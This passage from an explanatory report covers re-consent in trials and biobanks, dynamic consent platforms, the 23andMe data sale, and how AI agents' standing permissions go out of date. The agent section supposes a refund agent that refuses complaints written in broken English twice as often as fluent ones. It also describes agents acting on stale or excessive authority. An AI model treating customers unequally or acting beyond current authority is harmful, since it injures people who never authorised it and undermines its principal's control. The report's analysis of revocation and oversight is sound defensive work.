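| MONICA, a heart disease study | Genetic research on stored blood | 93% of 1,409 agreed to academic research and 91% to commercial research |
| HUNT 2, a Norwegian health study | Adding a genomics component | 1,185 of 61,426 withdrew (1.9%) |

Nearly everyone who is asked again says yes, and Wallace and colleagues consider two possible explanations. Professionals may be worrying about dangers that don't trouble participants, or people may agree partly because someone has asked them. If the second is true, high agreement doesn't show that researchers could have skipped the question. Wallace and colleagues found too little evidence to tell these explanations apart.

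The minority who refuse are also a reason to ask. In the dementia study, about one in nine eligible people declined to share genetic data, and the people who agreed can't consent for them.

### What do people want to be asked about?

For *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* (2017), Dixon-Woods, Kocman and colleagues interviewed 24 participants in Generation Scotland, a collection of samples and health data from more than 30,000 volunteers. The researchers described an imaginary biobank for heart research and eight ways it might change, such as letting a company use the samples or extending the research to cancer.

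The interviewees didn't generally want to approve every project. They considered whether a change went beyond what they had agreed with the researchers, and whether it could harm them or damage the biobank's reputation. When they were worried about risk, that concern outweighed everything else. Seventeen of the 24 cited risk as a reason to require re-consent before researchers checked participants' police records, compared with four for a study of diet and educational achievement.

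Some people did not mind a company using their data but still wanted researchers to ask them, because the original agreement had excluded companies. So someone who wants to be asked won't necessarily refuse. The interviewers also could not have predicted each person's answer from the type of research, because people disagreed about every scenario.

That makes it hard for an ethics committee to list the changes that require re-consent. Most interviewees (21 of 24) wanted to choose from a menu of permitted uses when they joined. They also wanted an oversight body, preferably including participants, to watch for changes that required a new decision. Dixon-Woods and colleagues think this combination is worth testing.

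Only 24 people took part, about a quarter of those invited. The researchers had deliberately invited 37 people who had refused an earlier request to send samples and data abroad, 37 who had agreed and 16 who hadn't replied. Yet 13 interviewees said they had agreed to the request and the other 11 didn't remember it, so either few refusers took part or some had forgotten refusing.

Larger surveys suggest a similar concern with the original bargain. *Evaluating the Consent Preferences of UK Research Volunteers* asked people when researchers could reuse their DNA without contacting them again:

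| New study | Happy without re-contact |
|---|---|
| Same researcher, same disease | 58% |
| Same researcher, different disease | 44% |
| Different researcher, same disease | 31% |
| Different researcher, different disease | 26% |

In *Consent Issues in Genetic Research*, a survey of 450 people from a cancer genetics registry, most participants wanted re-consent before researchers studied an unrelated condition or shared data with another institution, and a new researcher mattered more to them than a new disease. If researchers only wanted to study a different gene for the same disease, participants preferred to be notified.

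Answers to hypothetical cases probably overstate how restrictive people will be. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which participants' hypothetical preferences were stricter than their actual responses. The surveys also concern changes in what researchers do with data, while the liver injuries change what researchers know about a drug. A participant could think the researchers have done everything they agreed to and still want to leave because of the injuries.

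### What happens after a safety warning?

Researchers have published very little about how many people leave a trial when asked to re-consent because of a new risk. Even the Women's Health Initiative's warning letters don't provide a figure, because there was no unwarned group to compare with.

*Perceptions, experiences, and motivation of COVID-19 vaccine trial participants in South Africa* describes a trial that re-consented participants three times: after changes to the age range and sample size, after the addition of a repeat HIV test, and after new safety information emerged. Staff explained the safety information by phone, or in person if a participant came in for her next visit. Researchers interviewed 25 participants, and only one could recall all three changes. Most remembered signing another form but not why.

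Recalling all three is a demanding test, and a participant who forgot about the larger sample size lost nothing important. People can also make a good decision and later forget the details. But the result is a reason to doubt that a signature proves a participant has taken in a warning.

Trials in emergency medicine provide some withdrawal figures, though for a different decision. Because unconscious patients can't consent at the start, researchers often enrol them first and ask them later. *Informed consent in critically ill adults participating to a randomized trial* lists refusal and withdrawal rates from 0.4% to 23.2% in such trials. Two French trials used similar consent procedures, yet 47 of 203 participants (23.2%) refused or withdrew in one and 2 of 270 (0.7%) in the other. These rates are a poor basis for predicting what participants in the liver trial would do.

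This gap makes it hard to tell whether safety re-consent would ruin trials, as some fear. Sponsors could fill much of the gap cheaply, because sites already record who has received new information and who has withdrawn. Trial reports could state how many participants heard about a new risk, how many left within a month, and how many of those gave the risk as their reason.

### What should silence mean?

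Suppose researchers write to 10,000 participants about a new use of their data. If 60% reply and 90% of those agree, 5,400 people have agreed, 600 have refused and 4,000 haven't answered. 5,400 people remain if the researchers treat silence as refusal, and 9,400 remain if they treat it as agreement. The choice of default therefore affects 4,000 people, compared with the 600 who refused.

Whether to treat silence as yes or no depends on what the 4,000 people who did not reply would have said. If 90% of them would also have agreed, treating silence as no excludes 3,600 willing people, while treating it as yes includes 400 unwilling ones. Treating it as no is then better only if including an unwilling person is more than nine times as bad as excluding a willing one. If half would have agreed, either default is wrong for 2,000 people, and treating silence as no is better if including an unwilling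 person is even slightly worse than excluding a willing one.

Nine times is a strict standard for sharing anonymous data with another university for the same kind of research, but a lenient one for giving someone a drug that may damage the liver.

Whether participants stay in by default probably explains much of the difference between studies. HUNT 2 told participants about the new research and let them withdraw, and it lost 1.9%. MONICA lost 13%, mainly because people refused or didn't reply. The Norwegians in HUNT 2 may simply have needed to do less to stay in, and may not have been much keener on genetic research than MONICA's participants.

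Silence is even harder to interpret when people may never have received the question. Cote, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)*, tried to reach 1,833 people from three lung cancer studies in Detroit, some of whom hadn't heard from researchers for ten years. The results were:

- 775 (42%) gave written consent
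- 678 (37%) could not be found
- 252 (14%) said they would return the form but never did
- 98 (5%) refused
- 30 (2%) were too ill to respond.

Researchers could use data from 42% of the participants if they included only people who returned a signed form, 56% if they also accepted agreement over the phone, and 95% if they excluded only those who refused. The 95% would include 678 people who didn't know they were being asked and so hadn't made a decision.

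The people who never returned the form are harder to classify. Some had lost it, and Cote and colleagues suggest that others may have been refusing politely. Researchers could settle many of these cases by recording the phone call and asking for a clear yes or no instead of a promise to post the form. The local ethics committee let researchers share the data of participants who had died, but they couldn't share the data of a living woman who had agreed on the phone and lost the form.

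In a drug trial, participants usually come back for more tablets, and the doctor can explain the new risk before handing them over, so silence should be less of a problem. If a participant doesn't come and nobody can reach her, staff should keep trying, particularly if stopping the drug suddenly is dangerous. They should not post her another month's tablets and treat her silence as consent.

Studies also need a sensible rule for participants who refuse new terms. Under the protocol for the *Emirates Heart Health Project*, a trial of diet and exercise coaching, researchers remove anyone who refuses to sign a revised consent form. That is reasonable if the revision affects everything the participant does. But if the only change is an extra blood test, she might want to refuse the test and keep the coaching. Researchers should let participants decline a new element whenever the trial can work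 without it. Otherwise, participants may sign just to avoid losing the rest.

### Is asking worth the cost?

Cote and colleagues estimate that their exercise cost about $47.60 for each person they tried to reach. In a sample of their records, interviewers made 8.6 calls for every consent. Fewer than half of the people consented, so the cost comes to about $113 per consent, or $890 per refusal. In the dementia study, the cost per person was similar, about $50, but the researchers were still in touch with participants and got more answers, including more refusals, so each refusal cost about $440.

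That is quite a lot to spend on finding each person who doesn't want to share anonymous data. But the money also paid for asking the people who agreed, and if they are like the participants in the dementia study, most of them value being asked. Cote and colleagues add that recruiting new participants would probably cost much more. Still, a study with a limited budget could reasonably ask people individually only about larger changes and announce smaller ones in a newsletter, or use a digital platform to ask more cheaply.

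The calculation is much easier for a serious safety risk. At $50 each, contacting all 2,000 people in the liver trial would cost $100,000. If 5% of them left, the trial would have spent $1,000 for each person who avoided a risk she didn't want to take. Those who stayed would learn which symptoms to report. A conversation with a doctor might cost more than a call from an interviewer, but staff wouldn't have to search for people who were already attending visits.

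Losing participants also matters scientifically if those who remain differ from those who leave. In the Detroit studies, researchers found current contact details for 72% of white participants but only 56% of black participants, and for 68% of women but 48% of men. Cote and colleagues report that consent rates didn't differ significantly once they had located people, but that comparison leaves out people who never returned the form. If we include them, 78% of the white participants they reached gave written consent, compared with 57% of the black participants. Black people made up 54% of those the researchers sought but only 40% of those who consented.

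A genetic database that loses black participants will be less useful for studying disease in black people. This is a serious problem, but few people refused, and the losses came mostly from lost addresses and unreturned forms. Researchers would lose fewer participants if they kept in regular contact, offered several ways to reply and accepted recorded verbal answers. Abandoning re-consent would also keep more people in the database, but it would ignore those who object.

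In a blinded trial, randomisation limits this problem but doesn't remove it. A warning should prompt similar numbers to leave each group, but someone with side effects may guess that she is taking the drug and be more likely to leave. If researchers stopped following her, the drug would look safer than it is. Researchers should therefore ask people who stop the tablets whether they will still come for blood tests.

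The worry that re-consent causes is harder to measure. Wallace and colleagues cite a survey of cancer patients who had donated tissue, in which 58% called re-consent a waste of time and money, yet 52% said they would feel respected and involved if researchers asked, so some people must have held both views. An unexpected letter may be unpleasant for a person who had lung cancer years ago. In the Detroit calls with detailed notes, nearly half of the participants had forgotten the original study. If the only change is a new gene for the same disease, the letter may do more harm than good. If the drug can damage the liver, some worry is useful because it makes people watch for symptoms.

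Routine signing worries researchers less than dropouts do, because it leaves the sample intact, but it can make re-consent pointless. In the South African trial, participants signed for a change in sample size as well as for new safety information. People asked to sign for both may reasonably conclude that a new form is just paperwork.

Researchers who ask for consent again can also leave out one of the main reasons to refuse. In *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, 14 investigators reported re-consenting participants before sending data to dbGaP. About a third of them hadn't told participants that someone might be able to identify them from the data.

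Fewer and shorter requests would help with both problems. For a serious new risk, a doctor could explain the change in a few minutes and ask the participant to say in her own words what is different before asking whether she wants to continue. Another signature means very little if she can't say what has changed.

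## How does dynamic consent work in biobanks, and what has it achieved?

Asking thousands of people for new consent by letter and phone is slow and expensive, so several research groups have started asking through websites instead. They have mostly done this for biobanks, which are collections of samples and health data that many research teams use over many years.

UK Biobank recruited half a million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. They gave samples, described their health and habits, and agreed to continuing access to their medical records. UK Biobank has since added scans and whole genome sequences, according to *The research relationship* (Thompson, Lyle and colleagues, 2025).

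Nobody can list a biobank's future uses at enrolment, because many depend on methods that scientists haven't invented yet. The rules can also change. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* reports that one agreement in Europe may cover up to 30 years.

The main risks to biobank donors are that someone identifies them from their data or uses it for a purpose they object to, since they don't take an experimental drug. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, point out that richer datasets make anonymisation less reliable. A privacy risk that was small at enrolment can therefore grow even if the biobank changes nothing.

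### Who decides about a new use?

Under study-specific consent, the kind people give when they join a drug trial, a biobank would have to ask every donor about every project. Cote and colleagues spent about $48 per person in Detroit. At that rate, asking all of UK Biobank's donors about one project would cost about $24 million.

Broad consent avoids that cost. A donor agrees once to a wide area of research, and an ethics committee usually checks whether each new use falls within that agreement, according to *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*. Unlike blanket consent, broad consent sets limits, which might exclude use by companies, for example.

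Under meta consent, donors first choose how they want to be asked for consent. A donor might give broad consent to university research but want a separate request for any commercial research. Dynamic consent puts such choices on a digital platform, where donors can change them later.

| Model | What donors decide | When | Who decides about a new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study-specific | Whether to join one described study | Before each study | Each donor, once a committee has approved the study |
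| Broad | Whether to allow a wide area of research | Once, at enrolment | The biobank, usually with an ethics committee |
| Meta | How researchers should ask about each kind of research | At enrolment, with later changes possible | The donor or the biobank, depending on her choice |
| Dynamic | Which uses to allow, and how often to hear about them | At enrolment and at any time afterwards | The donor, among the uses that the biobank offers and a committee approves |

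Dynamic consent overlaps with other consent models. On the platform that Kaye and colleagues propose, a donor could give broad consent, ask to decide case by case, or set different preferences for different kinds of research. Dynamic consent is therefore mainly a way of recording and revising decisions, which may be broad or specific. General claims about it are hard to test because two platforms may offer donors very different choices.

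### Following one change through a platform

Kaye and colleagues describe how a dynamic consent platform could handle a data request, such as a drug company asking a heart disease biobank for genetic data to study dementia. *‘CTRL’* (Haas, Teare and colleagues, 2021) describes a working platform that the research network Australian Genomics built for its own study. The name stands for "control".

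The biobank and an ethics committee first decide whether the dementia study is acceptable. If they approve it, the software sorts donors by their existing settings. It includes those who allow companies to do this kind of research, leaves out those who don't, and sends a message to those who want to decide case by case.

After getting the message, a donor logs in and reads a short explanation, which she can expand for more detail. On CTRL, she can answer questions about sharing with "yes", "no" or "not sure". "Not sure" has the same effect as "no", although people who tested the site found the option's meaning unclear.

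The platform then has to connect her answer to her data. Kaye and colleagues propose encrypting the two together, so that anyone who receives the data also receives machine-readable rules for using it. CTRL converts answers into standard codes for permitted uses. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, developed these codes for whole datasets, but CTRL applies them to individuals. Physical samples, such as blood, can't carry encrypted rules, so the biobank's staff must check the consent record before releasing any.

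Next, the biobank updates what researchers can access. When someone changes her consent choices on CTRL, staff see the change in a daily report, and the most urgent information also goes directly into the study database. The database keeps a history of every change, so staff can check what she agreed to on any date.

Finally, donors should be able to see what they agreed to and what happened to their data. CTRL has a news page, and participants can choose to receive alerts when researchers share their data for further studies. A platform in Queensland emails people a copy of their consent. Health workers there wanted the platform to list the papers that had used each person's data, but the pilot version didn't include this.

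CTRL's designers kept the choices simple by having participants select the types of organisation they approve of and, separately, the types of research. With four types of organisation and five types of research, that would mean nine choices instead of 20 for every combination. But participants can't specify, for example, that universities may study anything while companies may study only the participant's own disease.

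### What a donor can't undo

The term "dynamic consent" comes from a 2008 project that wanted people to control consent "as easily as turning on a tap", according to Teare, Prictor and Kaye (2020), in *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research*. However, withdrawing consent can't undo the use already made of a person's samples or data.

Suppose the donor withdraws after the drug company has downloaded her data and published its results. The biobank can stop sharing her data and destroy her remaining blood, but it can't remove her from the published analysis or directly delete the company's copy of her data. It could require deletion by contract, but it would have to rely on the company to comply.

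The copy of her genome sequence should worry her more than the publication. The sequence could still identify her in ten years, whereas the published average over 100,000 people reveals almost nothing about her.

One remedy is to keep the data in one place and let researchers analyse it there without downloading it. Haas and colleagues think this suits dynamic consent well, but they warn that results may become less reliable if the dataset keeps changing. A biobank could preserve an old version so that others can check published findings, but then it would be keeping data from people who have withdrawn.

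Withdrawal is also often all or nothing, so a donor who objects only to use by insurance companies must either accept that use or leave. Kaye and colleagues suggest that donors may be less likely to leave if they can refuse particular uses, which seems plausible.

Donors can also withdraw only while they are alive, mentally capable and aware of what researchers are doing. UK Biobank's consent form lets researchers keep using a donor's data after the donor dies or loses mental capacity. Its surviving donors are now roughly 56 to 89 years old, so each year fewer will be able to withdraw.

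### Four systems in use

CHRIS, a health study in South Tyrol in northern Italy, began in 2011 and was one of the first to use dynamic consent. Teare and colleagues report that the study saved notable resources by changing how it recruited people.

RUDY, a British study of rare diseases, followed in 2014. Most of its participants have not updated their choices. Teare and colleagues suggest that people may be satisfied with their original decisions, or may not care enough to look at them again. Log-in records would help to distinguish these explanations, because someone who opens her settings and changes nothing has at least had a chance to reconsider.

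Australian Genomics planned to recruit up to 5,000 patients across 18 projects on rare diseases and cancer. It built the CTRL platform in about five months, during a year-long project. It originally wanted patients and staff to go through the online consent together at the clinic, but many clinics lacked computers or tablets. Most people therefore sign a paper form first and can register for CTRL afterwards. Another project adapted the platform to recruit up to 10,000 couples for genetic screening. Both recruitment figures are targets, so they don't show how many people use the platform.

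A patient who never registers for CTRL remains covered by the broad consent she gave on paper. If she registers and answers "not sure" about sharing her data, that counts as a refusal, so she becomes harder to include than if she had never registered.

Queensland's ATHENA programme aims to recruit more than a million people through the public health system. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* (Xiong, Bonner and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of its platform with 99 people, randomly selected from 615 who had taken part in a COVID-19 study and agreed to further contact. Staff phoned these 99 people about a new genetic study and sent log-in details to those who were interested.

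| Stage | People | Share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 99 | 100% |
| Reached | 67 | 68% |
| Agreed to receive the platform | 59 | 60% |
| Logged on | 44 | 44% |
| Agreed to share contact details with the new study | 25 | 25% |
| Completed a survey about the platform | 17 | 17% |

The abstract gives the number of people who shared their details as 22 instead of 25, but its figure of 57% matches 25 of the 44 who logged on, not 22.

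These people were unusually willing, since they came from the 615 (62%) of the COVID-19 study's 995 original patients who had agreed to further contact. If the 99 were typical of the 615, about 27% of the original patients would have logged on. Every log-in also followed a phone call, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a biobank relied on email alone. Participants made only one decision, so it also doesn't show whether people revise their choices over time.

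### Do people like it, understand it or use it?

*A rapid review of the benefits and challenges of dynamic consent* (Lay, Gasparini and colleagues, 2025) searched five databases for articles published up to May 2023 that reported participants' or researchers' experiences. Of the 1,611 papers screened, only 12 met the criteria. The review identified 31 benefits and 8 challenges from these, and concluded that dynamic consent is valuable and that some of its challenges can be overcome.

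The 31 and 8 are counts of themes, so they don't show that the benefits outweigh the challenges. Most of the 12 papers were qualitative. Interviews can show why someone values a platform, but they can't establish that it keeps more people in a study. Lay and colleagues call for research to measure its effects on recruitment, retention and participants' experience, and to find out whether people want to change their consent and actually do.

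The evidence that people like dynamic consent is fairly consistent. All 13 people the Queensland team interviewed before building the platform were positive about the idea. Of the 17 who completed the later survey, 13 had a good overall experience and 12 liked being able to make choices. But the survey was on the platform, so the 55 people who never logged on could not answer it.

There is less evidence about understanding. In the same survey, 14 of the 17 found the information clear, but nobody tested whether they had understood it. Haas and colleagues planned to measure knowledge of genomic testing, regret about decisions and trust in researchers, which would be more informative.

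Actual use seems modest. Teare and colleagues describe 2013 focus groups with donors from three biobanks. The donors liked the idea of reviewing their choices, but many couldn't imagine wanting to change them. They were more interested in contact with the research team and news about its progress.

A good newsletter and a phone number might therefore provide much of what donors want. A fair trial would compare dynamic consent with broad consent plus regular news. Comparing it with a paper form followed by years without contact would probably exaggerate its benefits.

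Consent choices can be worth offering even if few people change them, just as the right to withdraw from a biobank matters even though few people use it. But a biobank has to decide how much to spend on a rarely used option, and the available evidence offers little guidance. Some of dynamic consent's developers, including Kaye and Teare, also helped to build CTRL and wrote much of the favourable literature, so independent evaluations would be especially useful.

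### Does it burden donors and weaken ethics review?

Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, objected that dynamic consent would require donors to consent repeatedly, often for trivial reasons. They also worried that some people would feel inadequate faced with the research's complexity. Teare and colleagues, who quote both objections, reply that the first misunderstands how flexible the platforms are. Kaye and colleagues similarly stress that a donor can choose broad consent and receive no updates.

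Letting donors choose their settings works well for those who do, but the biobank must still choose a default for everyone else. If it approves 200 projects a year and asks about each one by default, donors will receive almost four requests a week, and many would soon stop reading them. If the default is broad consent, the requests stop, but donors who never log in have much the same arrangement as before dynamic consent.

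Teare and colleagues compare the problem with cookie notices, which people face on every website they visit. A platform for a single study can at least group minor choices and require more attention for important ones. They would like one site for all of a person's research decisions. This would reduce repetition but put a lot of sensitive information about each person in one place.

Steinsbekk and colleagues' other main worry was about ethics review. If donors can refuse any project they dislike, a committee may feel less need to reject a doubtful one. This would be a serious loss, because donors can judge whether a study fits their values but usually can't tell whether its methods are sound or its security adequate. A committee can also consider the interests of donors' relatives, who share some of their genes but have no say through the platform.

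Dynamic consent doesn't require weaker ethics review. Australian Genomics needed ethics approval to introduce CTRL, and any change to the meaning of a consent question must go back to the committee. But these requirements don't show whether committees remain as strict once donors can opt out. The safest approach is for a committee to judge each project as if donors could not opt out.

Online consent can also exclude people without good internet access or much confidence with technology, who are more likely to be old, poor or ill. Kaye and colleagues suggest letting a carer help or providing a tablet in the clinic, and recommend keeping face-to-face contact. Australian Genomics still offers paper forms, and in 2021 it was planning translations. These measures are sensible, but they reduce the savings that make online consent attractive.

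They also don't help with donors who have internet access but never log in. For a minor change, it seems reasonable to leave these donors' settings as they are. But if a biobank wants to sell access to a new kind of company, or learns that people can be identified from data it had called anonymous, it should contact these donors another way before sharing anything more.

### What did UK Biobank's donors expect?

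Hospital laboratories often keep tissue from biopsies. UK Biobank wanted to know whether donors who had agreed to share their medical records had also agreed to share this tissue. Its survey found that about half of respondents didn't realise their records might include tissue. The Human Tissue Authority, a regulator, replied that further consent might be necessary because the consent form didn't mention tissue and donors might be surprised.

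Thompson and colleagues then held 12 focus groups with 94 donors. The donors mostly saw no important difference between tissue and data, and didn't want UK Biobank to ask again. Some had forgotten agreeing to share their records, but still saw no need for another request. They thought decisions about research were UK Biobank's job, and worried that repeated requests would waste money and drive people away.

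This is good evidence that at least some donors value being left alone, but weaker evidence about the other half a million. People who attend a 90-minute discussion without pay are probably more enthusiastic than most, and a member of UK Biobank's staff was at every group to answer questions afterwards. Even if the 94 participants had been chosen at random and had all agreed, up to about 3% of donors, or around 15,000 people, could still disagree.

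Leftover biopsy tissue is also an easy case, because researchers would use it for the kind of work donors had in mind when they joined. *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025) discusses uses that donors were less likely to expect. UK Biobank has approved access for insurers and genetic ancestry companies such as 23andMe. Its consent form referred to health-related research, but the information leaflet described commercial use in terms of finding new treatments. Barn argues that this left out information donors needed and may have invalidated their consent.

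When critics objected to the insurers' access, UK Biobank replied that donors had agreed to health-related research in the public interest by approved researchers, including commercial ones. It counts more accurate assessment of disease risk as such research. The leaflet also included a promise that insurers wouldn't receive any individual's information, which some people took to mean that insurers would have no access at all.

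UK Biobank's reading of the form is defensible, but donors shouldn't have to guess that "health-related research" includes helping an insurer predict risk. Consent also isn't the main legal basis on which UK Biobank processes data, which may settle the legal question but doesn't make the leaflet clearer.

Dynamic consent could have helped here by letting donors refuse access to insurers while staying in UK Biobank. It would have been much less useful in another of Barn's examples. A researcher gained access in 2015 to study the genetics of traits such as height and cognitive ability, and later co-founded a company that screens embryos. A donor might have allowed the original study. By the time she learned about the company, researchers would already have used her data to develop the prediction method, and changing her settings wouldn't remove her contribution.

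Donors therefore also need a committee that considers what others may do with the results. Barn reports that an in-house committee has replaced the independent council that oversaw UK Biobank's ethics. The donors in Thompson and colleagues' study were content to leave decisions to UK Biobank because they trusted its safeguards, and some mentioned ethics review. Because these donors accept not being asked, there is reason to strengthen that review.

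### The sale of 23andMe

23andMe sold DNA tests directly to the public and held genetic data from roughly 15 million customers. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and put the data up for sale. On 9 June, a coalition of US states filed a complaint and an objection to the sale, according to the Michigan Attorney General's Office's *AG Nessel Enters Multistate Legal Fight to Protect Genetic Information* (2025).

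In their filing, quoted in Fox 2 Detroit's *States take legal action as 23andMe attempts to sell customer genetic information*, the states argued that "express, informed consent by each customer is necessary" before a transfer, so they didn't oppose every possible sale. 23andMe replied that the law and data protection rules allowed the sale, according to heise online's *US states file suit against 23andMe sale*.

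California also objected, under a state law that requires a customer's explicit consent before anyone sells or transfers her genetic data. Two courts overruled the objection. The buyer was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit founded by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. California appealed. In October 2026 it announced a $6 million settlement covering the sale and an earlier data breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *23andMe to pay $6 million to settle allegations* (2026). The settlement still needed court approval.

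The states had a reasonable case, because a customer who trusts one company with her DNA hasn't necessarily agreed to trust its buyer, even if the buyer plans to do the same research. Her data could also remain sensitive throughout her life and her children's lives.

But individual consent would have been hard to obtain. If 42% of customers had returned a signed form, the rate in Detroit, nearly 9 million people's data would have been left with a bankrupt company. Someone would have had to delete it or pay to keep it safe. Deleting it would have respected people who never agreed to the sale, but some customers would have lost results they had paid for and wanted to keep.

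Customers instead have the right to ask for deletion, as the California Attorney General's Office confirms in *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026). This is an opt-out system, so anyone who missed the news has in effect agreed. For those people, conditions on the buyer matter more than choices on a website. The sale terms included stronger data security and an advisory board, according to *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Announces $18 Million Multistate Settlement with 23andme* (2026), from the Alaska Attorney General's Office. TTAM, the buyer, also agreed to follow comprehensive privacy laws without exception.

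A dynamic consent platform would have helped only if it had let customers decide in advance what should happen when the company changed hands. Even then, the new owner would control the platform, and customers would depend on it to honour their choices. The sale may also have affected UK Biobank donors who had never bought a test and so had no 23andMe account to delete. Barn reports that 23andMe accessed UK Biobank data twice in 2022, and thinks the sale plausibly included tools developed with that data.

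## How do the standing permissions of AI agents work, and how do they go out of date?

A biobank donor who never logs in to update her consent stays bound by choices she made years ago. The permissions someone gives an AI agent can go out of date much sooner, because the agent may act many times a day while its software, its task and the services it uses all change.

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions. A chatbot might draft a reply to a customer's complaint, while an agent could send it and refund the customer. An agent acts through tools, which are functions such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026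 for one connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A standing mandate is authority that the principal gives once, so that the agent can keep acting without approval for each action. Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent in January to handle refund requests and lets it pay back up to $100 at a time. In July, the agent is still issuing refunds under the same mandate.

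### How an agent gets its authority

The owner's instruction is the least precise part of the mandate. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "triage these tickets", which states a goal without listing the permitted actions. The agent has to infer which actions are allowed, and different ways of reaching the same goal can need different permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to an outside service, and an instruction to write the report doesn't specify which.

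To carry out the instruction, the agent needs credentials. The simplest is an API key, a secret string that works for any program holding it. A more careful option is an OAuth token, which a server issues after the user consents. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) explains that a token expresses consent, scope and duration, and that its contents can't adapt after it is issued. The scope is often coarse. For example, the scope "email.send" lets an agent send email but doesn't specify to whom, about what or for which task.

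Some actions also need an approval, which is a person's explicit confirmation. The agent might ask the owner to confirm its first refund, then offer to remember her answer. If she approves a $40 refund to one customer and accepts the offer, it may be unclear whether she means to allow refunds to that customer, any refund of up to $40, or every refund the agent considers justified. She can't know what she has agreed to unless the program shows her which of these it has stored.

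Businesses that run agents on the large cloud platforms can also limit what those agents do. According to Surapani and colleagues, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can restrict an agent to certain categories of tool, Google's Vertex AI Agent Builder ties a credential to each tool, and Microsoft's Azure gives the running program a role with set access. These limits cover types of action, but the credentials don't record which task justifies a particular payment, so the payment service can't check whether that task is still under way.

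### Five ways a permission goes stale

A permission can go out of date when the agent, its task, its surroundings, or its principal changes, or when people learn something new about the agent's effects.

A developer might replace the model behind the refund agent, much as developers may retrain an AI tool halfway through a clinical trial. The new model keeps the old one's credentials even if nobody has tested it on refunds. New tools can also make a standing permission out of date. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. They recommend requiring fresh approval or a new set of limits whenever a tool is added.

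A permission can outlast its task. If the owner set up the refund agent for a product recall, the agent can keep giving refunds after the recall ends. Completing a task can also use up the authority given for it. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they can buy two items.

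An agent may use tools that other companies run. Zhou and Zhang point out that such a tool may begin forwarding data to an outside service while keeping its name and accepting the same inputs. The refund agent would call it as before, but customers' addresses would now go somewhere the owner never approved.

A principal may change her mind, or her circumstances may change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) cites an example from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. A purchasing agent obtains authorization, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase goes ahead under the earlier token. The principal may also be someone else by then, for instance if the agent works for a shop that has a new owner.

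People can also discover something about what the agent has been doing all along. Suppose that in July the shop's owner compares 400 complaints in fluent English with 400 in broken English, and finds that the agent refused 32 of the fluent complaints and 64 of the others. That gap is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, although the two groups of complaints might differ in other ways. The model, task, tools and owner are the same as in January. As with the liver injuries, only the evidence has changed, and no single refusal would have revealed the pattern. The harm also falls on the customers, who never gave the agent permission.

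### Why an expiry date solves only part of the problem

Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for authority that was once valid but becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work proceeds. Their article is a narrative review of 89 sources, so it describes a design problem but doesn't measure how often that problem causes harm. Anyone who obtains a stale permission may also misuse it.

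An expiry date limits how long an agent can act on an outdated permission. Suppose a permission lasts 30 days and a relevant change is equally likely to come on any of them. After a change, the agent will act on the outdated permission for an average of 15 days, which at 20 refunds a day is 300 refunds. If the permission lasted only one day, the average would fall to half a day, or 10 refunds, but the owner would have to renew it 30 times as often.

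Expiry dates also follow the calendar instead of the task. As Surapani and colleagues note, a token may still be valid after its task is complete. If the agent finishes the recall in two days, a 30-day token leaves it with 28 days of authority it no longer needs. A token can expire in the middle of a long task, and the system may then renew it without reconstructing what the token was for. An action that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth, after the agent has passed parts of the work to other programs.

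Surapani and colleagues therefore want systems to track the token's lifetime and also whether the task is still running, when somebody approved it, how many times the agent has acted and whether anyone has revoked the permission. They also suggest limiting how many times a permission can be used and adding checkpoints at which the agent must obtain authority again, though they warn that asking too often tires people out.

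Ibrahim and Li treat delegation as a contract with conditions, which the system checks at each request. Their examples include "expires in 10 seconds" and "valid only on secure hardware". An employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company's network. If the agent moves outside, the permission stops working without anyone revoking it. This is a good way to handle changes that somebody foresaw. However, the shop's owner could not have written a condition about complaints in broken English unless she had thought of that possibility.

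Revocation needs no such foresight, because the principal can withdraw permission whenever she learns of a problem. Surapani and colleagues list events that should prompt it, including the end of the task, a change of model or instructions, a leaked credential and an abnormal pattern of actions. How much revocation achieves depends on how far an action has already gone. Zhou and Zhang distinguish these cases:

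- Revocation can stop an agent from reading a data source again.
- Information the agent has already stored needs separate controls.
- Revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted, so the service handling the request has to cooperate.
- Nobody can recall information that has already reached a recipient.

Biobank donors face the same limit when researchers have already downloaded their data. An agent's principal may also be unsure what has happened. If a refund request times out, revoking the agent's access prevents a second attempt, but the principal won't know whether the customer got the money until the payment service confirms it.

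Revocation also shares the main weakness of a trial participant's right to withdraw, which is that someone has to tell the person holding it that there is a reason to use it. Two 2026 proposals try to solve this by having software respond to particular events.

### Anumati

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) deals with agents that use the services of other agents. The shop's agent might send its refund records to an outside data-analysis agent and accept that service's terms on the owner's behalf. Kadaboina notes that under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a contract formed by an electronic agent can bind the person it acts for, even if she doesn't know the contract exists.

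The proposal works as follows:

1. The service publishes a numbered version of its usage policy, divided into separate clauses.
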